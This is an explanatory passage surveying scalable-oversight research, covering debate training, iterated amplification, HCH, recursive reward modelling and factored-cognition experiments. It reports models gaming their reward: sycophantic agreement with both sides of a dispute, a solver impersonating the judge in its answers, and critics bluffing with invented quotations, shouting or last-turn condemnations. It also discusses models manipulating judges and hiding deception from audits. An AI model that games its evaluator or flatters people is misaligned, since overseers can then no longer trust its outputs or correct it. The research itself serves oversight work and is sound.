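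Flattery can also hide disagreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which 11 models, in 48% of cases, supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. If the uncle and his niece each ask such a model about the wedding toast, it may tell them both they are right. Both will rate it highly without being any closer to agreeing on a toast.

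Grading answers against a written rubric changes which tricks work. A model can meet every criterion while its answers get worse overall, and it can exploit the biases of the model that applies the rubric, as *RubricArmor* (2026) reports from other studies. Some models have learned to fool the judge by adding long evaluations of their own work, according to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Rubric Dropout* proposes leaving out a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so that the model never optimises against one fixed list. To detect hacking, *Rubric Dropout* also used a second, stronger judge to grade the same answers and checked whether the gap between the two sets of scores widened. This check works only while developers have a better judge than the one used in training.

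### Training models to win debates

Another remedy is debate, which rewards a second model for exposing the first one's tricks. The experiments in the last two sections used models as debaters without training them to debate, but Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained theirs in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model argued for assigned answers to questions about a story hidden from the judge. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on people's verdicts in earlier debates. They trained the debaters with a form of DPO in which a speech earned more reward the more confident the judge later became in that debater's answer.

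Training raised the debaters' win rate against other versions of the model from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. Consultants trained in the same way, but with no opponent, also became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate. After training, the debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story, while the consultants seem to have quoted less and repeated themselves more. The debaters' new skills also worked on a different judge, GPT-4o, much more reliably than the consultants' did, which suggests that the consultants had partly learned one judge's weaknesses.

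Refutation seems to have contributed little. When the judge read two consultants' speeches side by side, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% for debates. The experiment also could not show whether debate training makes a model's own answers more accurate, because the researchers told each debater which answer to defend.

### Debate training on mathematics problems

In the August 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues let the model choose its own answer. Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob criticises the solution, and a judge decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. A single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model from Google plays both Alice and Bob and learns from both roles. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays unchanged throughout training. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the validation problems, which were set aside for testing. Alice started slightly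 below that level and soon passed it.

The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each debate. If six favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. Averaging makes the reward less noisy but can't remove a mistake the judge makes all eight times. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that rewarded Alice directly for answering correctly. In the baseline, Alice submitted her solution to the judge without a critic.

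| Training reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with known answers. The gain is only 2.1 percentage points, and the top figure comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% chance that debate's peak was really higher than the baseline's. They admit this is overconfident, because their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

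What happened after the peak matters more. To follow the judge's performance, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares its verdicts with the truth:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{A_{\text{right}}\,X_{\text{wrong}}-A_{\text{wrong}}\,X_{\text{right}}}{\sqrt{N_{\text{approved}}\,N_{\text{rejected}}\,N_{\text{right}}\,N_{\text{wrong}}}}.$$

The judge approves $A_{\text{right}}$ right answers and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ wrong ones, and rejects $X_{\text{right}}$ right answers and $X_{\text{wrong}}$ wrong ones. Each $N$ is the total number of answers of that kind. A perfect judge scores 1. A judge that approves 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones scores 0, because its approval doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

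In the baseline, this coefficient fell steadily. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy declined, as in the invented example at the start. She had learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or an imaginary Bob. About 90% of her solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

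With Bob present, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing. This helps on tasks without an answer key, where developers cannot see when accuracy peaks and so don't know when to stop training. The table compares the two methods at their peak accuracy, and the gap between them would be wider for a developer who trained for too long.

However, the comparison is not perfectly even. Kenton and colleagues trained the debate runs with steps a quarter the size of the baseline's to keep the contest between the two players stable, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower learning alone may have delayed hacking. It is a less obvious explanation for the higher peak, but a baseline with the same slow settings would have made the result easier to interpret.

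Hacking also generalised to new problems more easily than mathematical skill. When Alice was trained on known answers, she did much better on the training problems than on new ones, but when she was trained on the judge's verdicts, her reward was more similar on the two sets. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick that fools the judge works on almost any problem, while mathematical skill is more specific. Rewarding hacking on a few problems could therefore affect a model's behaviour on many others.

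They also tried showing the judge two of Alice's solutions and asking which was better, as annotators do in reward modelling. They hoped a correct solution would make a bad one easier to recognise. Instead, Alice hacked this judge faster than the one that saw a single solution, because the two-solution judge chose partly on grounds other than correctness.

### Why Bob needed a word limit

Bob gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects Alice's answer, even if it is correct. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew steadily longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. If Bob wins whatever Alice writes, she gets about the same reward for right and wrong answers, so she no longer learns any mathematics from it.

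Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising him for exceeding the limit. This worked at all three lengths, but it may also stop Bob from explaining a subtle error properly. They think that without such restrictions, debate training probably leads to hacking the judge by default.

Bob also has the advantage of seeing Alice's solution before he writes, so he can tailor his critique to it. The researchers instructed him to confirm correct solutions but rewarded him for attacking them. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Training also overrode Alice's instructions. When the researchers told her to give wrong answers, she still reached about the same peak accuracy as before.

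Kenton and colleagues say that Bob's dishonesty is acceptable as long as it makes Alice more accurate, since developers would discard Bob after training and keep only her first answer. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues the client's case regardless of guilt. But his behaviour did not reassure them. Among other things, he used bold type and capital letters, and demanded that the judge reject a "catastrophic" flaw.

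Part of the difficulty was convincing the judge of the truth. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for classifying solutions correctly, and he learned to do it well. When they instead rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. The judge may have been too noisy for him to learn from or too hard to sway.

An extra round of debate, in which Alice could reply to Bob, helped when the judge was weaker but made no difference with the stronger judge. To weaken the judge, the researchers turned off its private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Bob often bluffed in front of this judge, for instance by inventing quotations from Alice's solution. Alice's reply made the judge more reliable and raised her accuracy almost to the level she had reached with the stronger judge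 and no reply. In her replies, Alice too began to use capital letters.

### Critics that exploit the judge

Wells and colleagues trained debaters on mathematics problems at about the same time. Kenton and colleagues report that the study found accuracy rose while critics learned to exploit the judge. The critic attacked correct solutions in harsh, emotive language. In a four-turn version, it sometimes agreed with the solution at first and then condemned it in the last turn, when the other side could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

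Accuracy can still rise, because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem. If right answers win 20% of the time and wrong ones 5%, the judge rejects most right answers, but the reward favours them over wrong ones. Wells and colleagues reported their main results for a single random seed, so another run might give different results.

Their debaters started out close to the limit of what the problems could measure, which Kenton and colleagues think led them to handicap their model by restricting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or word fragments. Wells and colleagues also allowed critiques several times as long as the 150 words Kenton and colleagues allowed. Their judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, was easily swayed by strong language, and their extra round gave the last word to the critic, while Kenton and colleagues gave it to Alice. Since Kenton and colleagues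 also saw the critic dominate when they set no word limit, the two studies agree more than their main results suggest.

For *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on the prover-estimator game, where one side divides up a claim and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. The game has theoretical guarantees, and they carefully matched the rewards to the theory, but they still describe misaligned incentives.

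### Does the critic need training?

Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment (2026) tested whether the two sides need to compete. They imitated training with best-of-$n$ sampling. For each question, one model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored every pairing of a solution with a critique of it. The researchers could strengthen either side separately by favouring the solutions that scored best or the critiques that lowered scores the most.

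On ten programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone yielded solutions that won the judge's approval more often but were correct less often. Adding an ordinary critic reversed the drop in accuracy. Choosing the most damaging critiques added almost nothing on these problems, visual puzzles or formal proofs. A reply from the solver improved accuracy on the programs and puzzles but reduced it on the proofs. In a follow-up comment, one researcher reported that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the harshest ones helped very little in most settings.

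This seems to contradict Kenton and colleagues, who found in preliminary tests that debate with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, and concluded that Bob must learn alongside Alice. The difference may come from the optimisation method. Best-of-$n$ can only select from solutions the original model already writes, one question at a time. It can't discover a trick such as impersonating the judge and then spread it to every problem, as Alice did over a long training run. An ordinary critic may be enough until the solver learns to beat it. Arcadia Alignment similarly suggests that a stronger critic might become useful only once the solver has begun to exploit the ordinary one. The main experiments also covered only 28 questions, and the estimates became noisier as the researchers optimised the critic harder, so the experiments could have missed a small benefit.

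### Would the results hold for human judges?

None of these experiments trained a model directly against human judges. Kenton, Wells, Gould and their colleagues all used language models as judges. Arnesen and colleagues came closest among the debate studies, since their judge was trained on people's verdicts, but nobody tested whether reading the trained debaters' speeches made people more accurate. Wen and colleagues measured the effect on people, but they trained their models against automatic substitutes for human judges and did not include a critic.

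Their results are a reason to worry about debate too, because tricks that the models learned from those substitutes also worked on people. A critic trained to sway a model judge might also learn to sway people, or it might learn habits that people would ignore, such as writing in capital letters. To find out, researchers could give one group of people speeches by trained critics and another group speeches by untrained critics, then compare how often each group approves a wrong answer or rejects a right one.

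Kenton and colleagues expect developers to use current models as judges when they train the next generation, because people can't read attempts that run to millions of tokens. People would design the rules of the debate and audit the results. The auditors would face the difficulty that Wen and colleagues describe, because in a spot check they would find only the errors they could recognise.

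## How does iterated amplification build an answer from many small judgements?

In iterated amplification, people only have to split questions into smaller ones and combine the replies, without having to spot the errors in a finished answer.

### The training loop

In their 2018 paper on amplification, Christiano and colleagues call the person $H$ and the model in training $X$. At first $X$ answers at random. Training then consists of these steps:

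1. $H$ receives a question $Q$ and asks a smaller question $Q_1$ that would help to answer it. A copy of $X$ replies with $A_1$. After $k$ such questions, $H$ writes an answer $A$ to the original one. The system records the whole exchange, $(Q, Q_1, A_1, \ldots, Q_k, A_k, A)$.
2. A second model, $H'$, learns from these records to predict which questions the person asks and how the person turns the replies into an answer.
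3. $H'$ takes the person's place and, with the help of copies of $X$, answers far more questions than a person would have time for.
4. $X$ learns to give these answers directly, without asking any smaller questions.
5. The improved $X$ replaces the old one, and the process repeats.

Working with several copies is called amplification, because the person and the copies together can do more than one copy alone. Training $X$ to reproduce their answers in a single step is called distillation. If $X_n$ is the model after $n$ rounds, then

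$$X_{n+1}=\text{Distill}\big(\text{Amplify}^{H}(X_n)\big).$$

In practice all the steps run at the same time. The person has to keep supplying new examples, because $H'$ must predict how the person would respond to a model whose replies keep changing. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this version imitative amplification, to distinguish it from versions that train the model with a reward.

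### One question over two rounds

Suppose a planner has to say which of two transit designs will cost less over thirty years. In the first round the copies' replies are useless, so she can answer only questions she could answer alone, such as how much design A's track will cost to maintain each year. The plans show 40 kilometres of track at £500,000 per kilometre, so she answers £20 million. After enough such examples, the model can work out these costs itself.

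In the second round she receives the thirty-year question again. She asks copies of the model what each design will cost to build and to maintain. Their answers are £900 million to build and £20 million a year to maintain for A, and £1,200 million and £8 million a year for B. She adds thirty years of maintenance to each building cost, which gives £1,500 million for A and £1,440 million for B, and answers that B is cheaper. The model learns to give that answer directly. In a later round, its answer can help with a larger question, such as which design is better for the city.

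Another planner might have chosen A from the same four figures, because planners often count future spending at less than its face value. With a discount of 3% a year, A costs about £1,292 million and B about £1,357 million.

The person therefore decides how to combine the replies, without a vote or a formula fixed in advance for weighting them. The planner can add the replies up, ignore one that looks wrong, or reject a design because of a single serious risk, and she can choose differently on the next question. Christiano and colleagues describe the objective as "implicit in the way that the human coordinates the copies of X". They hope the model will learn value judgements, such as how to weigh immediate costs against distant ones, as well as how to estimate costs.

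If developers hired several planners and only some discounted future costs, $H'$ would learn both habits. It might then discount A's costs but not B's, and calculate that A is £148 million cheaper. Neither group would have found a gap even half as large.

### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano calls an idealised version of this process HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, without end. If each Hugh asks five questions and the tree of copies stops ten levels below the first Hugh, about 12 million Hughs contribute to one answer. Training doesn't need to build this tree, because each round splits questions only once and relies on what the model learned in earlier rounds.

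The answer represents the judgement Hugh himself might reach if he had far longer to think. Christiano offered HCH as the best available way to define "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, while admitting that it had plenty of problems. All 12 million Hughs share the same values and blind spots, so HCH is an attempt to solve the checking problem for one person and does not address the disagreement problem. A commuter's HCH and a pensioner's HCH could produce the same costs and forecasts and still recommend different transit systems. Developers would still need a voting rule to get one decision for both.

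A reader of the post objected that more than one machine may fit this circular definition, including some strange ones. For instance, if Hugh always passed each question on unchanged and repeated the reply, any answer would fit the definition. Starting with Hugh alone and adding one level at a time removes the ambiguity, although the answer may then depend on how many levels are added.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account, distinguishes two kinds of HCH. In the weak kind, people can only pass questions down and answers up. In the strong kind, they can also talk to each other directly and write to a shared memory, which makes it easier to build knowledge that no single person has. A trained model learns to produce the answers of this tree of people but may reach them by quite different reasoning, so Zhu warns against imagining that the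 model contains the tree.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five puzzles with known solutions. A hand-written program took the place of the person. It could look up single facts, such as whether two points in a network are linked, and it had a rule for splitting each kind of question.

| Puzzle | How the program splits the question | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|
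| Follow an item through up to 63 identical reshuffles of 64 items | Follow it through half of them, then through the other half | 7,000 |
| Find the value of a variable in a chain of 64 definitions | Find the values of the two variables in its definition | 6,000 |
| Add up a function over all six-digit binary strings that match a pattern | Fill the first gap in the pattern with 0, then with 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |
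| Find the label of the group to which a point belongs | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask again from there | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | Find the first stop on the way, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

In the first puzzle, the program can follow an item through two or three reshuffles by looking each one up. Once the model has learned to do this, the program can follow an item through seven. It gets the item's position after three reshuffles from one copy of the model, gets its position after three more from another copy, and looks up the last reshuffle itself. Later rounds extend the limit to 15, 31 and finally 63.

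In the network puzzle, finding the first stop is hard to divide into easier parts, so the program compares two candidates instead. One comes from the model, and the other is either from another copy of the model or a neighbouring point picked at random. If both are valid, the model estimates how far each is from the destination, and the program keeps the closer one. Even a model that guesses badly can improve this way, as long as choosing between two guesses gives better results than accepting the first.

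The researchers compared amplification with supervised learning, which trained the same kind of model directly on correct answers. Amplification solved all five puzzles with at worst a modest slowdown, and it used about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed at most 24,000 calls to the program. Amplification needed so few calls because $H'$ had to learn only how to split questions and combine replies, which is much simpler than learning to solve the puzzles.

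Real tasks would need many more examples, and Christiano and colleagues thought imitating a person might require a high-quality language model. Such models were a distant prospect in 2018 but are now widely available. Christiano and Amodei wrote that later versions of the method would probably include feedback from actual people.

### Recursive reward modelling

In these experiments the model learned by copying answers. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many applications would instead use the amplified system to provide a reward. A month later, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed such a method, recursive reward modelling, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*.

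Developers first train an assistant, $A_1$, by ordinary reward modelling on a task that people can judge. $A_1$ then helps people judge the work of a more capable system, $A_2$, which helps them judge $A_3$. Leike and colleagues give the example of training a system to write fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take people too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and people can train the assistants by judging their work.

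This method combines judgements twice. First, the reader combines the assistants' reports into an opinion of the novel as she sees fit, as the planner did with the cost estimates. Training a reward model then combines many such opinions into one scoring function. If the readers have different tastes, the choice of voting rule matters as much as it does in ordinary reward modelling. Leike and colleagues set aside the question of whose preferences to follow and considered a single user.

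A model trained with a reward may find a better answer than the amplified system would, even one nobody would have put together, provided people can recognise it as good, while a model trained to copy that system's answers can at best match it in each round. Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. They acknowledge that this fails for yes-or-no questions, since checking a bare "yes" can be as hard as answering the question, but they expect it to hold if the system must also explain its answer.

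However, the model may also find answers that exploit gaps in the evaluation. If the assistants check plot, grammar and characters but nobody checks for plagiarism, the model may score highly by copying other people's books. Leike and colleagues therefore require the list of checks to be complete. They suggest having one system propose the list and another look for omissions, which helps only if the second system can find what the first missed.

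### Can people split any hard question?

For amplification to work, Christiano and colleagues need only assume that a person working with several copies of the model can do better than one copy alone, even if inefficiently. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the model can still learn from them. The copies can also work one after another, so a task doesn't have to divide into parts that they can do at the same time.

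The more ambitious assumption is that enough rounds of this will eventually solve very hard problems. It is closely related to the factored cognition hypothesis, which holds that people can split hard thinking into small tasks for workers who each see only their own part. Zhu defends the assumption with a thought experiment about Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than three centuries to prove. Suppose someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove the theorem in 2,000 years. If each 20-point drop in IQ made the work take 100 times as long, someone with an IQ of 120 could do it in two billion years. The figures are guesses, and the argument concerns one person who remembers everything learned along the way, while in amplification each copy begins with only the question it receives.

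In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that knowledge can build up across such copies. He imagines workers who begin the day knowing arithmetic, can learn algebra by the evening, and then stop. He asks how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that relies on calculus. People can picture some parts of calculus through everyday ideas such as acceleration, but he knows of no such picture for this method.

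Christiano replied that they disagreed about how far people can divide up thinking, and proposed finding simple tasks on which their predictions differed and running experiments. In the comments, he asked a sceptical reader whether 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could match one scientist working for a year. The reader thought they plausibly could, since a newcomer could learn in a week what earlier scientists had discovered and add to it. But the reader doubted that even a trillion scientists could do so with ten minutes each, because nobody could understand enough of the problem in that time to do more than follow instructions. On this view, whether amplification works depends heavily on how small the pieces are.

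### Good workers and bad results

Yudkowsky also argues that a team of well-meaning workers may do harm if none of them understands the whole task. He compares them to the man in John Searle's Chinese room, who doesn't understand Chinese but answers messages in it by following written rules. The man could not use the room to order the food he likes. Similarly, workers who handle small pieces of a design could not apply their good intentions to it, because they wouldn't know what it was for.

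Zhu gives a more ordinary example. Someone asks a team to increase YouTube's revenue. One group decides that this requires more views and asks a second group to increase them, which it does by counting every view three times. Each group has done what it was asked, but revenue is no higher.

Christiano agreed that good parts do not guarantee a good whole. But he argued that harmful aims come from a process that searches hard for results that satisfy the wrong standard, rather than from chance. He planned to start with weak systems that do no such searching, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. He conceded that if the team ended up running a harmful search anyway, "we're back to square one". When a commenter accused him of claiming to have removed the pressure towards bad behaviour, he replied that removing it was the goal.

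It is unclear whether a team can solve difficult problems without such a search. Recursive reward modelling seems more vulnerable to this objection than imitation, because it trains the system to produce whatever people and their assistants rate highly. Yudkowsky predicted that a system much cleverer than its judges would learn to manipulate them if it were trained to win their approval, and weaker models have since learned to exploit their judges in this way.

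### Does distillation preserve good behaviour?

Yudkowsky was most interested in the proposal's idea of imitation. A model rewarded for writing a program that solves a Rubik's cube might write one that also secretly sends phone signals, and testing whether the program solves the cube wouldn't reveal this. An exact imitation of a decent person would do only what that person would do. But he argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them, since it is easier to build a Go program that beats a great player than one whose moves a scholar would mistake for that player's own. A system that could imitate people exactly would therefore already be extremely powerful, and developers would first need a way to make it safe.

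Christiano accepted that exact imitation was unrealistic and said he did not rely on it. According to Zhu, imitation mainly gets each new model started, and most of the protection comes from oversight. The new model is stronger than the old one but weaker than a team of copies of the old one. The team can examine a random sample of the new model's decisions, ask for its reasons and penalise it severely for deception. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes a version in which the amplified system also inspects the model during training.

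The penalties would have to be large. If undetected cheating earns a model 1 point more than honesty and the team examines one decision in a hundred, the penalty must exceed 99 points for honesty to score higher on average. If the team misses half the cheating it examines, the penalty must exceed 199. If it cannot recognise the cheating at all, no penalty is large enough. The audits therefore depend on an accurate account of the model's reasoning, and Zhu calls getting one a major open problem.

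The amount of computation required is another difficulty. Yudkowsky had thought Christiano was suggesting training a million different imitators and discarding any that made dishonest predictions. Christiano had since become pessimistic about this approach, and thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly make a method uncompetitive.

The loop must also keep small errors from growing. In the 2018 experiments, the amplified system was slightly less accurate on each level of questions than the model was on the level below, because each correct answer required several correct replies. The researchers limited these errors by making the puzzles harder only once the model reached 85% accuracy, and by having the program return a question mark when replies contradicted each other. Accuracy is seldom so easy to measure on real questions. Leike and colleagues leave open whether an assistant's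 mistakes lead to larger ones in the next system, and suggest using several assistants to catch each other's errors.

People may not catch these mistakes either. Shi and colleagues tested a related method in which a model splits up a task, fills in the parts it is confident about and leaves the rest to people. Overall accuracy rose by 2 percentage points, but accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions that the model alone got wrong.

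### Splitting tasks without a person

The training organisation BlueDot reported that by early 2024 little safety research was pursuing direct task decomposition, because many problems are hard in practice to split into simple parts. The general idea still appears in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), where Google DeepMind sets out its plans and proposes reducing questions that are too hard for people to supervise to ones they can hopefully supervise.

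Developers also use the name for methods in which no person combines the parts. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) describes language models trained by "Iterated Distillation and Amplification". Here amplification means giving the model more computation, for example by letting it reason at length or check several attempts, and distillation trains it to produce the improved answer directly. The company presents this as a way to get past the limits of human overseers. But if no person coordinates the work, the way the parts are combined can no longer reflect what anyone wants.

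Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, kept the tree of copies and trained a model to manage it. Their model decides when to give part of a task to a copy of itself, what to ask for and how to combine the results. The copies can delegate too, and the trees in their tests went up to ten levels deep. A copy that receives task $t$ and creates a set $C$ of subtasks earns the reward

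$$R(t)=s(t)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}s(c),$$

where $s$ measures success from 0 to 1 and $\lambda$ sets the size of a bonus for useful delegation. If a copy solves its task, three of its four subtasks succeed and $\lambda$ is 0.4, it earns 1.3. The bonus depends on the average success of the subtasks, so the model gains nothing by creating extra ones.

The trained model solved harder problems than those it had practised on, and some that were too long for it to read at once. This is good evidence that a model can learn to split tasks and combine the results. However, its answers were scored from outside the tree, by either an automatic check or another model. To train such a system on the transit question, someone would first have to decide how much future costs matter and build that decision into the reward.

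## Does splitting a task into parts work in practice?

Christiano's sceptical reader doubted that any number of workers could solve a hard problem if each had only ten minutes. In autumn 2018 the research organisation Ought ran a relay with the same time limit, in which each programmer worked on a mathematical puzzle and then passed the notes and code to someone new to the puzzle. One programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

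The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, which is within the range for one person working alone. Players spent much of that time catching up, and one player sometimes needed the full ten minutes to read the puzzle and the earlier notes. On one puzzle, a wrong line of code went uncorrected through a chain of 41 players. Players made more progress when someone had left them a job they could do without understanding the rest of the puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The volunteers were new to this way of working, so practice might have improved the results.

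### Judging an argument one step at a time

Relay players could read everything their predecessors had written. Ought (2020) then tested a stricter form of factored cognition, in which each worker sees only one part of the task. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported this claim with several smaller claims, and supported each of those with quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against the smaller claims. The judges, who had not read the review, each saw one step at a time and estimated how likely it was to hold.

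Ought needed two rules to combine these estimates. The first took a chosen percentile of the judges' estimates for each step. If four judges say 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. A lower percentile gives sceptical judges more influence. The second rule accepted the main claim only if every step scored above a threshold, so one weak step could reject it. This protects against false claims but can also reject true ones. If each sound step has an independent 90% chance of approval, a sound argument passes 66% of the time with four steps and 1.5% of the time with forty.

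With the best settings, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones, classifying 69% correctly. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. However, Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, and they let the most sceptical judge of each step practically decide the result. When Ought used the 25th percentile of the judges' estimates and a threshold of 50%, accuracy fell to 59%. The judges disagreed so widely about the same steps that the result depended heavily on how Ought pooled their estimates. Accuracy was 65% with simpler arguments that had quotations but no smaller claims, so adding the smaller claims may not have helped.

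When the method accepted a false claim, the judges had usually failed to notice that evidence was missing. For example, one false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the quotations, Ebert called the activists "kids" and "brats", meaning immature people in their twenties. The full review made this clear, but the second expert could not find a short quotation that showed it.

### Summaries of summaries

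In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI tried a much larger task, training GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, that averaged over 100,000 words. A fixed procedure cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book.

To produce training data for individual steps, annotators wrote summaries and chose between pairs of the model's summaries. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices. Annotators compared each summary only with the text the model had been given for that step, so they didn't have to read the book. Collecting the same kind of data on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgement. Wu and colleagues describe their method as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed way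 of splitting the task, though they did not go on to train a model to summarise a whole book directly.

To test the result, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, but on average they were much worse than the human ones. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than the summaries at any single step, because errors accumulated from one step to the next.

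Many of the summaries read like lists of events. A version of the model trained only on human-written examples summarised Barack Obama's memoir, and its best-rated attempt introduces a woman called Laura, who has breast cancer, then moves straight on to Middle East policy. Other mistakes came from missing context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand for a dance, and the model reported this as a marriage proposal. An annotator who saw only that passage might well have approved the summary. Wu and colleagues expect similar trouble with mystery novels, where a detail may become important only at the end, and with love or resentment that builds up through moments too small to appear in any chapter summary.

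### Handing over the search for flaws

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by keeping the whole answer in view and delegating only the search for flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to critique summaries. People who saw eight of its critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone, in about the same time.

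The extra flaws could have been trivial or imaginary, so the researchers also asked people to write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Evaluators found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the assisted evaluators' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for unassisted evaluators, so the help did not noticeably lower their quality.

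Saunders and colleagues found that their model did not put every flaw it could detect into words. They compared how well it could pick the better of two summaries using either its own score for whether a summary contained flaws or people's ratings of how serious the flaws in its written critiques were. The scores worked better, and larger models did not close the gap. This limits how much critiques can help, because a person can check a stated flaw against the text but can do little with a bare score.

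McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code, using RLHF to train models as critics. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated "flawless". But they sometimes invented bugs, which could lead a reviewer to reject good code. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer.

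### Losing sight of the question

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts, answered them and stated its confidence in each answer. People had to answer the parts where its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total. The model then combined all the replies into a final answer. The researchers tested this method on questions the model was especially unsure about.

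| Type of question | People alone | With delegation | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up on the web | 45% | 55% | 30% |
| Long stories | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Very hard academic questions | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Graduate-level science | 50% | 8% | 33% |
| Detecting deception (three sets) | 17%, 57% and 100% | 0% in all three | – |

Factual questions often required a chain of searches, such as finding the year of an event and then a politician who took office that year, and people could look up each fact separately. On the stories, the model passed almost nothing to people, so the improvement over unaided readers came from the model's own work. The 18% in the third row is only two correct answers, and each deception set had at most ten questions. Across all question types, delegation did not significantly change people's accuracy, whether the model's own answer was right or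 wrong.

The deception questions were about whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini split the question into ten smaller ones about gardening, including weeds and how to deter cats, and none about the tutor's behaviour. In another transcript, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model produced fourteen questions about things like spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered them all confidently and sent none to a person.

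People could not correct this by answering their parts well, because the question that mattered was not one of the parts. Sending people the parts where the model had low confidence didn't help either. Xu and colleagues found that, across the deception sets, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

This failure involved one way of splitting the task, and others may work better. Sandoval and Rushing (2025), cited by both complementarity studies, report that factored cognition strengthens the monitoring of untrusted AI. In their follow-up, Shi and colleagues had the model state the overall objective first and explain how each part served it. Overall accuracy rose slightly, but people corrected fewer of the model's mistakes. One likely reason is that the model left them little to do. On a set of questions about different cultures,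 it had already answered 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its work. On detailed plans that were unsafe, people's accuracy was 89.7% without help and 84.9% with delegation. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not show that the assistance caused the differences.

### Delegation without human judgement

Agents can also learn to split tasks with no people involved. Gandhi and colleagues compared their model, which delegates to copies of itself, with one trained to work alone. In a crafting game where players must make the ingredients before the final item, the delegating model solved 88% of the hardest tasks and the solo model 20%. On 50 questions that required web research, the delegating model got 40% right and the solo model 24%. Developers already offer this kind of delegation in products, including the coding agents Claude Code and Codex.

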